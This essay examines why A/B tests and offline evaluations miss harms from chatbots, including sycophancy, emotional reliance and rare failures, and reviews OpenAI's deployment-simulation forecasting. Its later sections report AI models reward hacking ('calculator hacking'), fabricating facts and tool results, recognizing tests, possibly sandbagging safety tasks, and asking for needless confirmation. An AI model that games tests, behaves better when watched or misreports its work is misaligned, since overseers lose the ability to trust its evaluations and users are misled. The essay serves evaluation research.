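If these had been A/B tests that recorded only the last two outcomes, the sycophantic version would have won all three.

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five percent apologized or admitted fault when the reply had disapproved of their actions, compared with 50 percent when it had endorsed them. Writing a message is closer to real behavior than giving a rating, though apologizing to an imaginary person has no consequences.

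It is less certain that people in the live chats misjudged their own conflicts. The researchers asked for ambiguous situations, and no outsider decided who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgment because the Reddit forum had a clear verdict on them, but the live chats better show that the effect also occurs when people discuss their own lives.

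Participants liked a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but this made no significant difference to how much it swayed them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which used the same measures of rightness and repair, reports a similar result for warnings. They changed people's opinion of the advice, but its effect on them stayed about the same. If an update lowers users' trust in flattering answers, a developer can't assume it also protects them from being swayed.

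### Whether users really prefer flattery

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants tended to interpret replies meant to be neutral as approval. They compared replies that endorsed participants with replies that criticized them, so the higher ratings for endorsement may partly reflect a dislike of criticism.

Two later studies support this reading. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot or with one altered to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The objective version did worst, with a mean rating for respect of 3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. But the ordinary chatbot scored highest for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26). *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies, from critical to extremely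 flattering, to personal and workplace conflicts. Ratings rose as replies became moderately supportive, then fell in most conditions when they became sycophantic, and people generally did not find very flattering replies warmer.

Crude flattery may therefore lower users' approval of a chatbot, and an A/B test could detect it. But the ordinary chatbot may not have been neutral, since Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. A moderately supportive answer can also do harm if it endorses a bad decision. If approval peaks at moderate support, a developer that maximizes approval will make a blunt model more supportive, whether or not the user deserves support.

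The usual engagement measures could miss the preference altogether. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants had about the same number of exchanges with every version of the chatbot, averaging from 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic version to 3.57 with the objective one.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) follows people over time and includes both the neutral condition that Cheng and colleagues lacked and a group that used no AI. It reports that sycophantic AI harms how people experience conversations with each other, which a rating of the chatbot would not measure.

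### The case for giving users what they like

User approval is often a good measure of usefulness. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out immediately whether it works, and usually knows better than the developer whether an answer solved the problem. Even in the mixed therapy experiment, the model gave sound advice to the users who rewarded it for doing so.

Users may also have good reasons to want warmth. People who feel that a chatbot doesn't respect them may ignore even accurate advice or stop asking for it. Someone who has had a bad day may want comfort and know that they are not getting an impartial verdict.

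The moral objection is that overriding users' preferences for their own good is paternalistic. Adults make many choices that others consider unwise, and a company that corrects them has to decide what is good for them. Researchers face the same problem when they define harm. Cheng and colleagues used judgments from Reddit and advice columnists, which probably reflect American norms. The researchers say that ideal behavior varies with the person, context and culture.

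This objection doesn't apply to the false booking, because the user wanted a table and an honest error message would have been more help in getting one than a false confirmation. The objection is also weak when the chatbot encourages someone to mistreat a partner or colleague, because intervening would protect the other person. It is strongest when a flattered user risks only their own money or happiness. A company could respect that user's choice by labeling the chatbot as agreeable and letting people decide whether to use it. But if the label doesn't reduce the chatbot's influence, people who freely choose it may still be misled about their own plans.

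### Evidence that could settle the question

It is easiest to test whether users want warmth or endorsement, because a developer can vary the two separately. When Cheng and colleagues did this, endorsement changed participants' judgments and intentions, while a warm tone had no significant effect on either. A chatbot could therefore disagree kindly. If users rated it highly, the conflict between approval and good advice would be smaller than it appears. If they still preferred endorsement, warmth would not explain the preference.

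Researchers need tasks with checkable answers to find out whether approval tracks usefulness. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had 557 participants try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and recorded both whether they found it and how confident they were. This design can detect a chatbot that makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Life advice rarely has a correct answer, but a developer could ask users to rate the same response again after acting on it. If most people stood by their first rating, the paternalism objection would be much stronger. Researchers can do a related check outside the laboratory using users' ratings of real Claude conversations.

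It also matters whether the advice changes what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed incentivized behavior, meaning choices with a real reward attached. The study compared AI with human advisers, so it doesn't contradict the experiments on sycophancy. But it is a reason to doubt that a half-point drop in willingness to apologize means many fewer apologies. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to a flattering or frank chatbot and asking the other person in the conflict a week later whether they had received an apology.

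## Harm that builds after the test has ended

A follow-up a week later would catch some harms that an immediate rating misses, but others take months to develop. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may see friends slightly less often each month, without any single week looking unusual. Meta usually ran its A/B tests for seven days. After a week, users have barely begun to change their habits, and the people a new version will eventually harm may not yet be worse off.

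### How much a two-week test can detect

Suppose that each month 1 percent of users who are not yet emotionally reliant on a new chatbot version become so, and that nobody recovers. After $t$ months, the reliant share of users is

$$1-(1-0.01)^t$$

| Time since release | Share of users who have become reliant |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5% |
| Three months | 3.0% |
| Six months | 5.9% |
| One year | 11.4% |

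Less than a twentieth of the first year's harm happens before a two-week test ends. An outcome averaged over the two weeks captures even less, because the affected users become reliant at different times. On an average day of the test, only about 0.25 percent of users are reliant.

More users can sometimes make up for a shorter test. Say the old version makes 0.5 percent of users reliant each month, and the developer can tell exactly who is reliant. By the sample-size rule used earlier, the developer needs about 9,500 users per arm to detect the difference after two weeks, and about 410 after a year. A popular chatbot easily has enough users for the two-week test. But adding users only works if the harm starts on the first day. If nobody becomes reliant on the new version until the third month, a two-week test will find none of those cases, however many users it includes. Including people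 who have used the chatbot for years doesn't help, because both groups spent those years with the old version.

A longer test can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose reliant users open the chatbot seven days a week and everyone else opens it on four. As more users become reliant on the new version, its average use exceeds that of a version that makes nobody reliant by 0.015 days a week after two weeks and by 0.34 days a week after a year. A developer that tracked return visits for the whole year would conclude that the update kept getting better.

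### Novelty and learning

Users also respond differently to a change once they are used to it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes two such effects seen at Microsoft. A novelty effect makes a change look better at first, because people try out new things. When Microsoft made its Hotmail link open in a new window, many users were probably surprised and clicked it several times. The initial gain shrank but did not disappear. A primacy effect makes a change look worse at first, because experienced users are slower until they learn the new layout.

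Many apparent trends are noise, though. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67 percent chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95 percent of results after three weeks. As data accumulate, the cumulative result drifts back toward zero, which looks like a trend. One of the steepest climbs that Kohavi and colleagues show came from an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. They suggest checking for a real novelty effect by looking only at new users, who have no old habits to adjust, or by leaving out the first week.

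### People who leave

Attrition, the loss of participants before the final measurement, can hide harm or even reverse a result. Suppose the old version of a chatbot leaves every user with a well-being score of 6.7 out of 10. Of 1,000 users who get the new version, 900 score 7 and 100 fall to 3, so the mean is 6.6. If half of those 100 quit before the final survey, the mean of the remaining 950 is 6.8, and the new version appears better. Meta's "engagement depth" has a similar weakness because it leaves out users who didn't engage during the test week.

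Quitting a companion chatbot is not always a bad sign, since people may stop because they got bored or made friends, as well as because it upset them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 returned, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether. The study found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being. It adjusted statistically for possible differences between the 743 people who did not return and those who did, but no adjustment can show what happened to the missing people. The study was also observational, since people chose how much to use the service.

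### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a randomized trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people in the final sample exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

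The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode with a kind of conversation. The modes were text, a neutral voice, and an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. One third of the people could discuss anything, another third got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

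Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence included distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use meant compulsive use that damaged other parts of life.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The differences between the randomized groups were also small. For the same amount of usage, people in the two voice groups scored 0.07 and 0.11 points lower on the five-point dependence scale than people who typed. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier and slightly less dependent than those who had open-ended conversations.

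The worst outcomes were among the heaviest users. This table gives the difference in final scores associated with one standard deviation more daily use, after adjustment for each person's earlier score:

| Outcome | Scale | Difference with heavier use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socializing with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

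These figures do not show that heavy use caused the harm. Fang and colleagues randomized the mode and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. A person whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and so talked to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for this, because the breakup came later. To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomize the amount of use, for instance by giving some participants a daily limit.

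The comparison of voice and text has a subtler version of the same problem. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 minutes for people with text, so when the researchers compare people with equal usage time, the two groups are no longer similar. Someone who types to a chatbot for eight minutes a day is probably keener on it than someone who speaks to it for eight minutes, which could make voice look safer than it is.

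The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so their baseline includes any dependence that formed during that week. The final sample also omits 61 percent of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded people who skipped three daily tasks in a row, sent too few messages, returned surveys late or used the wrong mode. The results would therefore leave out a participant who disliked the chatbot enough to avoid it.

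### What newer trials found

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom for short chatbot conversations every weekday for four weeks, and 89 percent finished. They altered the internal activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very "relationship-seeking", and randomly assigned each participant to one. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in a lasting bond.

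In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others. But each week participants felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also left people more interested in having an AI companion in the future.

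About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate, with moderate statistical evidence, that one additional person develops this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The increase in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect ordinary reluctance to see something end.

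A longer A/B test on engagement would still have chosen the warm versions, which were ahead even in the twentieth session. It would have corrected the estimate of their lead but not detected the attachment, because detecting attachment required a separate question.

Established questionnaires on mental and social health showed no effect of relationship-seeking AI. For emotional health, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which is narrow enough to rule out a sizable average effect within a month, but a few people could still have been severely affected. Participants assigned to emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

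An A/B test also misses any effect that both versions share. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) instead randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the sites. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

The people who took the long break became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others and met more people in person. Some reported asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. The amount they worked, their general well-being and their mood did not change detectably.

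Some effects appeared only after the two-week break ended, so a study that stopped then would have missed them. At the end of the break, the groups did not differ significantly in how competent or autonomous they felt. Two weeks later, the long-break group was still less lonely and scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both competence and autonomy. People in this group also said they were still using AI less, so the later effects may come from continued lower use rather than the break itself.

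This trial has its own weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and the loneliness result is not far from the usual threshold for statistical significance. The long-break group was more likely to complete the main study's final survey (86 percent, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group), possibly because the long break paid an $80 bonus and the short one $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out. However, they recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, and the most dependent users probably refused.

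Other studies have found benefits. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, including over the course of a week. It also describes a six-week study in which college students who got a wellness-oriented companion reported better emotional and general well-being than students who didn't. But in another experiment, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant.

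These results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. A chatbot built for well-being may be better than nothing but worse than a friend, and replacing a colleague's help with a chatbot's is a third comparison. None of these randomized trials kept people in their assigned condition for longer than six weeks. In the example with 1 percent a month, a four-week trial would find about 1 percent of users reliant, compared with 11 percent after a year. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) raises the further possibility that a person could lose social contact without feeling lonely at first and only later find it harder to connect with others.

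### How search companies measured delayed effects

Search companies had the same problem long before chatbot developers did. Kohavi and colleagues report that a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. Two of the company's main measures of progress still improved, with queries per user rising by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. People had to search again because the first results were useless, and the advertisements looked more attractive by comparison.

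The researchers traced the confusion to what a query count contains:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

An experiment can't measure the number of users, because the experimenter decides how many are in each group. Queries per session should fall when search improves, provided that people still find what they need. Bing made the remaining factor, sessions per user, a key component of its success measure, reasoning that satisfied people come back. This measure suits a search engine better than a chatbot, because people may return to a chatbot out of attachment rather than satisfaction, and few people become attached to a search engine.

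The effects of a bad experience can also outlast the test. Kohavi and colleagues describe another case in which a bug gave users a "really bad experience", and three months after it ended their behavior had not fully recovered. Microsoft was reusing the same groups of people for new experiments, so the old harm distorted the new results.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), a study of advertising at Google, defines the long-term effect of a change as its impact once users have fully adapted to it. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but people who see many poor ones learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the researchers separated this learning from the immediate effect.

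They first tried to follow the difference between two groups over several months. This failed because the learning effect was small, while the immediate effect changed with the season and with other updates. So they gave both groups the same version after the treatment ended. Any remaining difference in behavior during this "post-period" must come from what the groups had experienced before.

This method gives no result until the treatment is over, which can take months. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a third group. Every day they drew a new random sample of users who normally got the old version and gave them the new one for that day only. A developer could do the same with a chatbot. Suppose that on day 90 the long-term users of the new version have 3.4 conversations on average and the one-day users have 3.0. Both groups have the same model that day, so the extra 0.4 comes from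 the 89 days of earlier exposure. The developer can make this comparison on any day and so follow the change as it happens.

In ten studies of different ad changes, users' willingness to click approached a new stable level along roughly this curve:

$$U(t)=U_\infty\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

Here $U_\infty$ is the eventual change and $\tau$ sets how quickly it happens. If $\tau$ were one month, users would have made 95 percent of the change after three months. The reliance example follows the same kind of curve, but its $\tau$ is about 100 months, so only 3 percent of the eventual change would appear in a three-month study. Google's studies usually lasted about three months, which is suitable for measuring habits that settle quickly.

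Because of these findings, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

Long-term holdout groups are a simpler design. The company withholds a series of changes from a small random set of users, then compares those users with everyone else. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis says Facebook keeps such a group to measure the cumulative effect of the thousands of experiments it runs. His study used one to examine nine years of exposure to ads.

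Kohavi and colleagues could not find a single Microsoft experiment in which novelty or learning turned a statistically significant gain into a significant loss, or the reverse. Effects more often grew in their original direction. This is good evidence that a two-week test usually gives the right sign for a metric. It is much weaker evidence about outcomes the company wasn't measuring. In the case of the Bing bug, for example, the metric had the right sign but did not mean what it appeared to mean.

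### Whether the same methods would work for chatbots

The main obstacle is that a model can be replaced before a long study of it ends. A three-month study of the mid-August 2025 version of OpenAI's fast default model would have ended just after OpenAI released that version's second successor. The result would still be somewhat useful if the later versions shared the behavior that caused the harm, but the developer would have to show that they did.

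A holdout group avoids this by comparing the old model with whatever has replaced it. If people in the holdout group are doing better after a year, the developer knows that something in the updates did harm, but not which update. The developer also has to keep some people on an outdated model, which becomes hard to defend once that model has a known fault. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have kept a random group on the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 for a year. If the developer fixes the old model for safety, the comparison becomes harder to interpret.

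Memory also complicates Google's method. Two people who search for the same thing can get the same page, whatever they did last month. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations may answer a long-term user differently from a one-day user, even though both use the same model. Any difference between the two users could then come from a change in the long-term user or from the model's notes about that user.

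Running a test for longer doesn't always make it more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for sessions per user barely narrowed over 31 days, because the variation in session counts between users grew as fast as the data accumulated. A more precise estimate required more users per day.

The alternative to waiting is a short-term stand-in, an early measurement that predicts the lasting outcome. Google built one from the quality of the ads that users saw, and used it to judge new changes without a three-month study each time. In general, if $\Delta S$ is a new version's effect on the stand-in, its effect on the lasting outcome is

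$$\Delta L = b\,\Delta S + c$$

where $b$ is the link between the two in past studies and $c$ is any effect that bypasses the stand-in. The prediction is good if $b$ still holds and $c$ is close to zero. Suppose that in earlier updates, each extra point of first-week satisfaction went with half a point of well-being six months later. A new model that raises satisfaction by 2 points should then raise well-being by 1. But if it also leads some users to neglect their friends, and this lowers average well-being by 3 points, the true effect is −2. The link can also fail through $b$, when a model earns its satisfaction by flattery and the earlier ones earned theirs by being useful.

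Google's experience suggests that a reliable stand-in takes a lot of work to build. Each long-term study supplied a single data point, so Hohnhold and colleagues had very few, and several came from similar changes. They warn that a model fitted to so little data can look more accurate than it is. Their model predicted the effects of many changes to the ads system, but changes to the page's appearance were much harder to model. A new chatbot version can alter tone, memory, accuracy and willingness to disagree all at once, so it differs more from previously studied changes than a new ad ranking does.

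Some short-term measures should be safer stand-ins for long-term harm than others. Satisfaction and return visits can rise with reliance, so it is more direct to ask users whether they feel distressed without the chatbot or have been seeing friends less. Kirk and colleagues found that people who felt sadder when conversations ended were also more interested in future AI companionship, but this is a correlation between two survey answers from the same month. To find out whether early distress predicts isolation a year later, a developer would have to follow users of several models for that year, including those who stopped using them.

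## How well offline tests predict behavior in real use

Developers have good reason to rely on offline evaluations, which take hours, whereas a study of lasting harm takes months. But an offline score measures how a model responds to prompts the developer chose, and the developer needs to know how it will respond to users' prompts. The score can mislead if no test covers a behavior, if the test conversations are too short, or if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In June 2026 OpenAI published an unusually direct check of how well offline tests predict real use. It forecast how often its models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real conversations.

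### Behaviors nobody wrote a test for

In April 2025 OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no test for it in its launch process. Other failures are hard to imagine beforehand, so a test designer would have little reason to look for them. For example, GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model from November 2025, sometimes used ChatGPT's web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developer intended.

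Even when a developer has a test for a behavior, the score may not show how common the behavior will be in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that developers usually build safety tests around situations in which models have misbehaved before. Suppose such situations make up 1 in 100,000 messages, and an update reduces the failure rate in them from 60 to 40 percent but introduces a new failure in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary messages. The test would show a third fewer failures, but failures per 100,000 messages would rise from 0.6 to about 10.4.

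### Short tests and long conversations

OpenAI's statement *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safety rules. A single-message test would record only the correct answer.

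Small failure rates also add up over a long conversation. Say a model gives an unsafe reply 0.1 percent of the time in the first 20 replies and 1 percent of the time after that. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation with 200 replies is

$$1-0.999^{20}\times 0.99^{180}\approx 84\%$$

A developer that tested only opening messages would measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If it assumed this rate stayed constant, it would estimate the risk of at least one failure over 200 replies at 18 percent.

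Some replies also look harmless when read one at a time. In the same statement, OpenAI describes a user who, after two nights without sleep, enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have missed the danger and subtly reinforced the belief by exploring the idea with curiosity. A grader who checked each reply for dangerous instructions would probably find none.

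Developers can write long test conversations in advance, but then the earlier replies come from the script instead of the model they are testing. Such a test can miss a model's tendency to become slightly more agreeable with each reply, because the model isn't responding to a conversation that includes its own earlier flattery. OpenAI's deliberately difficult simulated users avoid this problem because they react to each reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations with these users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

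### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness can make a test result misleading even when the test covers the right behavior. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass and then behave worse with users.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full account of OpenAI's June study, measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also used a monitor to search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about grading or oversight. The simulated conversations in this table are real ones in which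 the researchers had GPT-5.2 write the last reply again:

| Source of the conversations | Labeled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
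| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column shows whether GPT-5.2 can recognize a test when asked, which is often easy. The model relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

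The other two columns matter more because they show what the model considered without prompting, and the tests differ greatly on them. One test of whether a model would sabotage safety research accounted for about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming samples and nearly all of the 26.8 percent. In eight of the other fourteen scheming tests, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning. A developer could therefore keep some traditional tests and discount others. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

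Simulated conversations produced slightly less awareness than real ones. One plausible reason, from a reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that tool errors and unexpected file changes seem to make models suspicious, and both are less common in a simulation that doesn't imitate tools.

The problem has become more serious with newer models. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested it for strategic deception and sabotage. With the most reasoning allowed, Astra expressed awareness of a test in 50.6 percent of samples. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The news outlet Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, the lead author of the June study, is very worried that Astra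 deliberately underperforms on some safety-related tasks. OpenAI's own tests found the model more aligned than its predecessor, and the company's published scores can't settle this internal disagreement.

### The five steps of deployment simulation

Deployment simulation uses real conversations as the test. Developers don't have to invent prompts, and the model gets few clues that it is in an evaluation. The method has five steps:

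1. Researchers choose random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of known behaviors, fix the grading instructions, and count how often each behavior occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
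5. After the release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Most benchmarks lack the fifth step. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies can be checked against production traffic and found wrong, but a score of 0.95 on a safety benchmark can't be checked that way.

Williams and Carroll, who had earlier trained models on feedback from simulated "gameable" users, carried out the new study with colleagues at OpenAI. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. They forecast GPT-5.4's behavior from conversations with GPT-5.2, and made similar forecasts retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

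The study tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate, help with violence, and encouragement of emotional reliance. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sycophancy was not one of the 20, although the mental health category covered replies that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. A language model graded only the last reply in each conversation.

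Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in system cards and launch decisions. The researchers turned models' scores on them into forecasts by fitting a line, on a logarithmic scale, between past scores and past rates in production. For the second method, they assumed that each behavior would remain as common as it had been with the previous model.

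### What the simulation predicted well

For behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). These cases come from all three forecast releases and cover only the nine kinds of disallowed content for which OpenAI had challenging prompts. Across all tracked behaviors, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of about 84 percent of the large changes.

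Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. In each of those three comparisons, neither model gave any unsafe answers to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the rate of unsafe answers in real use rose or fell by a factor of 2.5 to 18. OpenAI would have needed more or harder prompts to see any difference.

Thirteen cases are too few to estimate either method's accuracy precisely. The gap is also narrower when small changes are included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Still, the simulation needed no specially written prompts and did at least as well as the method OpenAI had been using to make launch decisions.

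The forecast rates were usually fairly close to the real ones. The researchers measured the error as

$$\max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

so a forecast of 10 and a true rate of 15 give an error of 1.5, as do a forecast of 15 and a true rate of 10. According to OpenAI, the median error was 1.5. Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviors are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any method that reproduced this ordering would get a high correlation.

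This table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
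| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows how useful the method can be. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as its predecessor, and the prediction was almost exactly right.

### What it predicted badly

Calculator hacking was about 21 times more common than forecast. The error for emotional reliance was smaller but arguably more worrying. The forecast was slightly below GPT-5.2's actual rate, so a developer would have expected little change, but the rate more than doubled. The comparison with challenging prompts leaves out emotional reliance and mental health, so the 92 percent figure doesn't cover two of the harms that matter most to vulnerable users.

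Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If a behavior occurs in $K$ of $N$ replies and the forecast rate is $p$, the penalty is

$$-\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

divided by $N$, and a lower number is better. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of 20 behaviors, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Common behaviors have the most influence on this average. The poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking more than cancelled the excellent one for tool results.

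The researchers point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't use this distinction before a release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change a lot. The comparison also favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behavior in the group that changed more. The better argument for the simulation is that the no-change assumption can never predict an increase.

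To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Let $F$ be the original forecast, $S$ the rate in this second simulation, and $P$ the rate in real use. Then

$$\frac{F}{P}=\frac{F}{S}\times\frac{S}{P}$$

The first ratio on the right reflects changes in what users wrote, since the model and the simulated environment are the same. The second reflects differences between the simulated environment and the real product, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The largest errors came mainly from these differences, without which the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate replies, which they have since fixed. Only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

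Rates also varied from week to week with the same model. For a typical behavior, this variation was greater than the change from one model to the next, although updates to system prompts may explain some of the weekly variation. Forecasts based on the latest conversations might therefore be more accurate than the study's, which drew on a longer period.

### What the simulation leaves out

The unreleased model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation. Even in a long conversation, the earlier replies come from the old model, and the user is reacting to those. The replayed conversations therefore can't show a new model gradually persuading users to confide in it or flattering them into more ambitious plans. OpenAI says that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments. Those experiments may justify testing a single reply for ordinary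 misbehavior, but the study graded only final replies and would not have detected harm that develops across a conversation.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, but such a behavior could occur up to 500 times in 100 million messages. The rule of three sets a similar limit on what any test with no observed failures can rule out. OpenAI still recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for tail risks.

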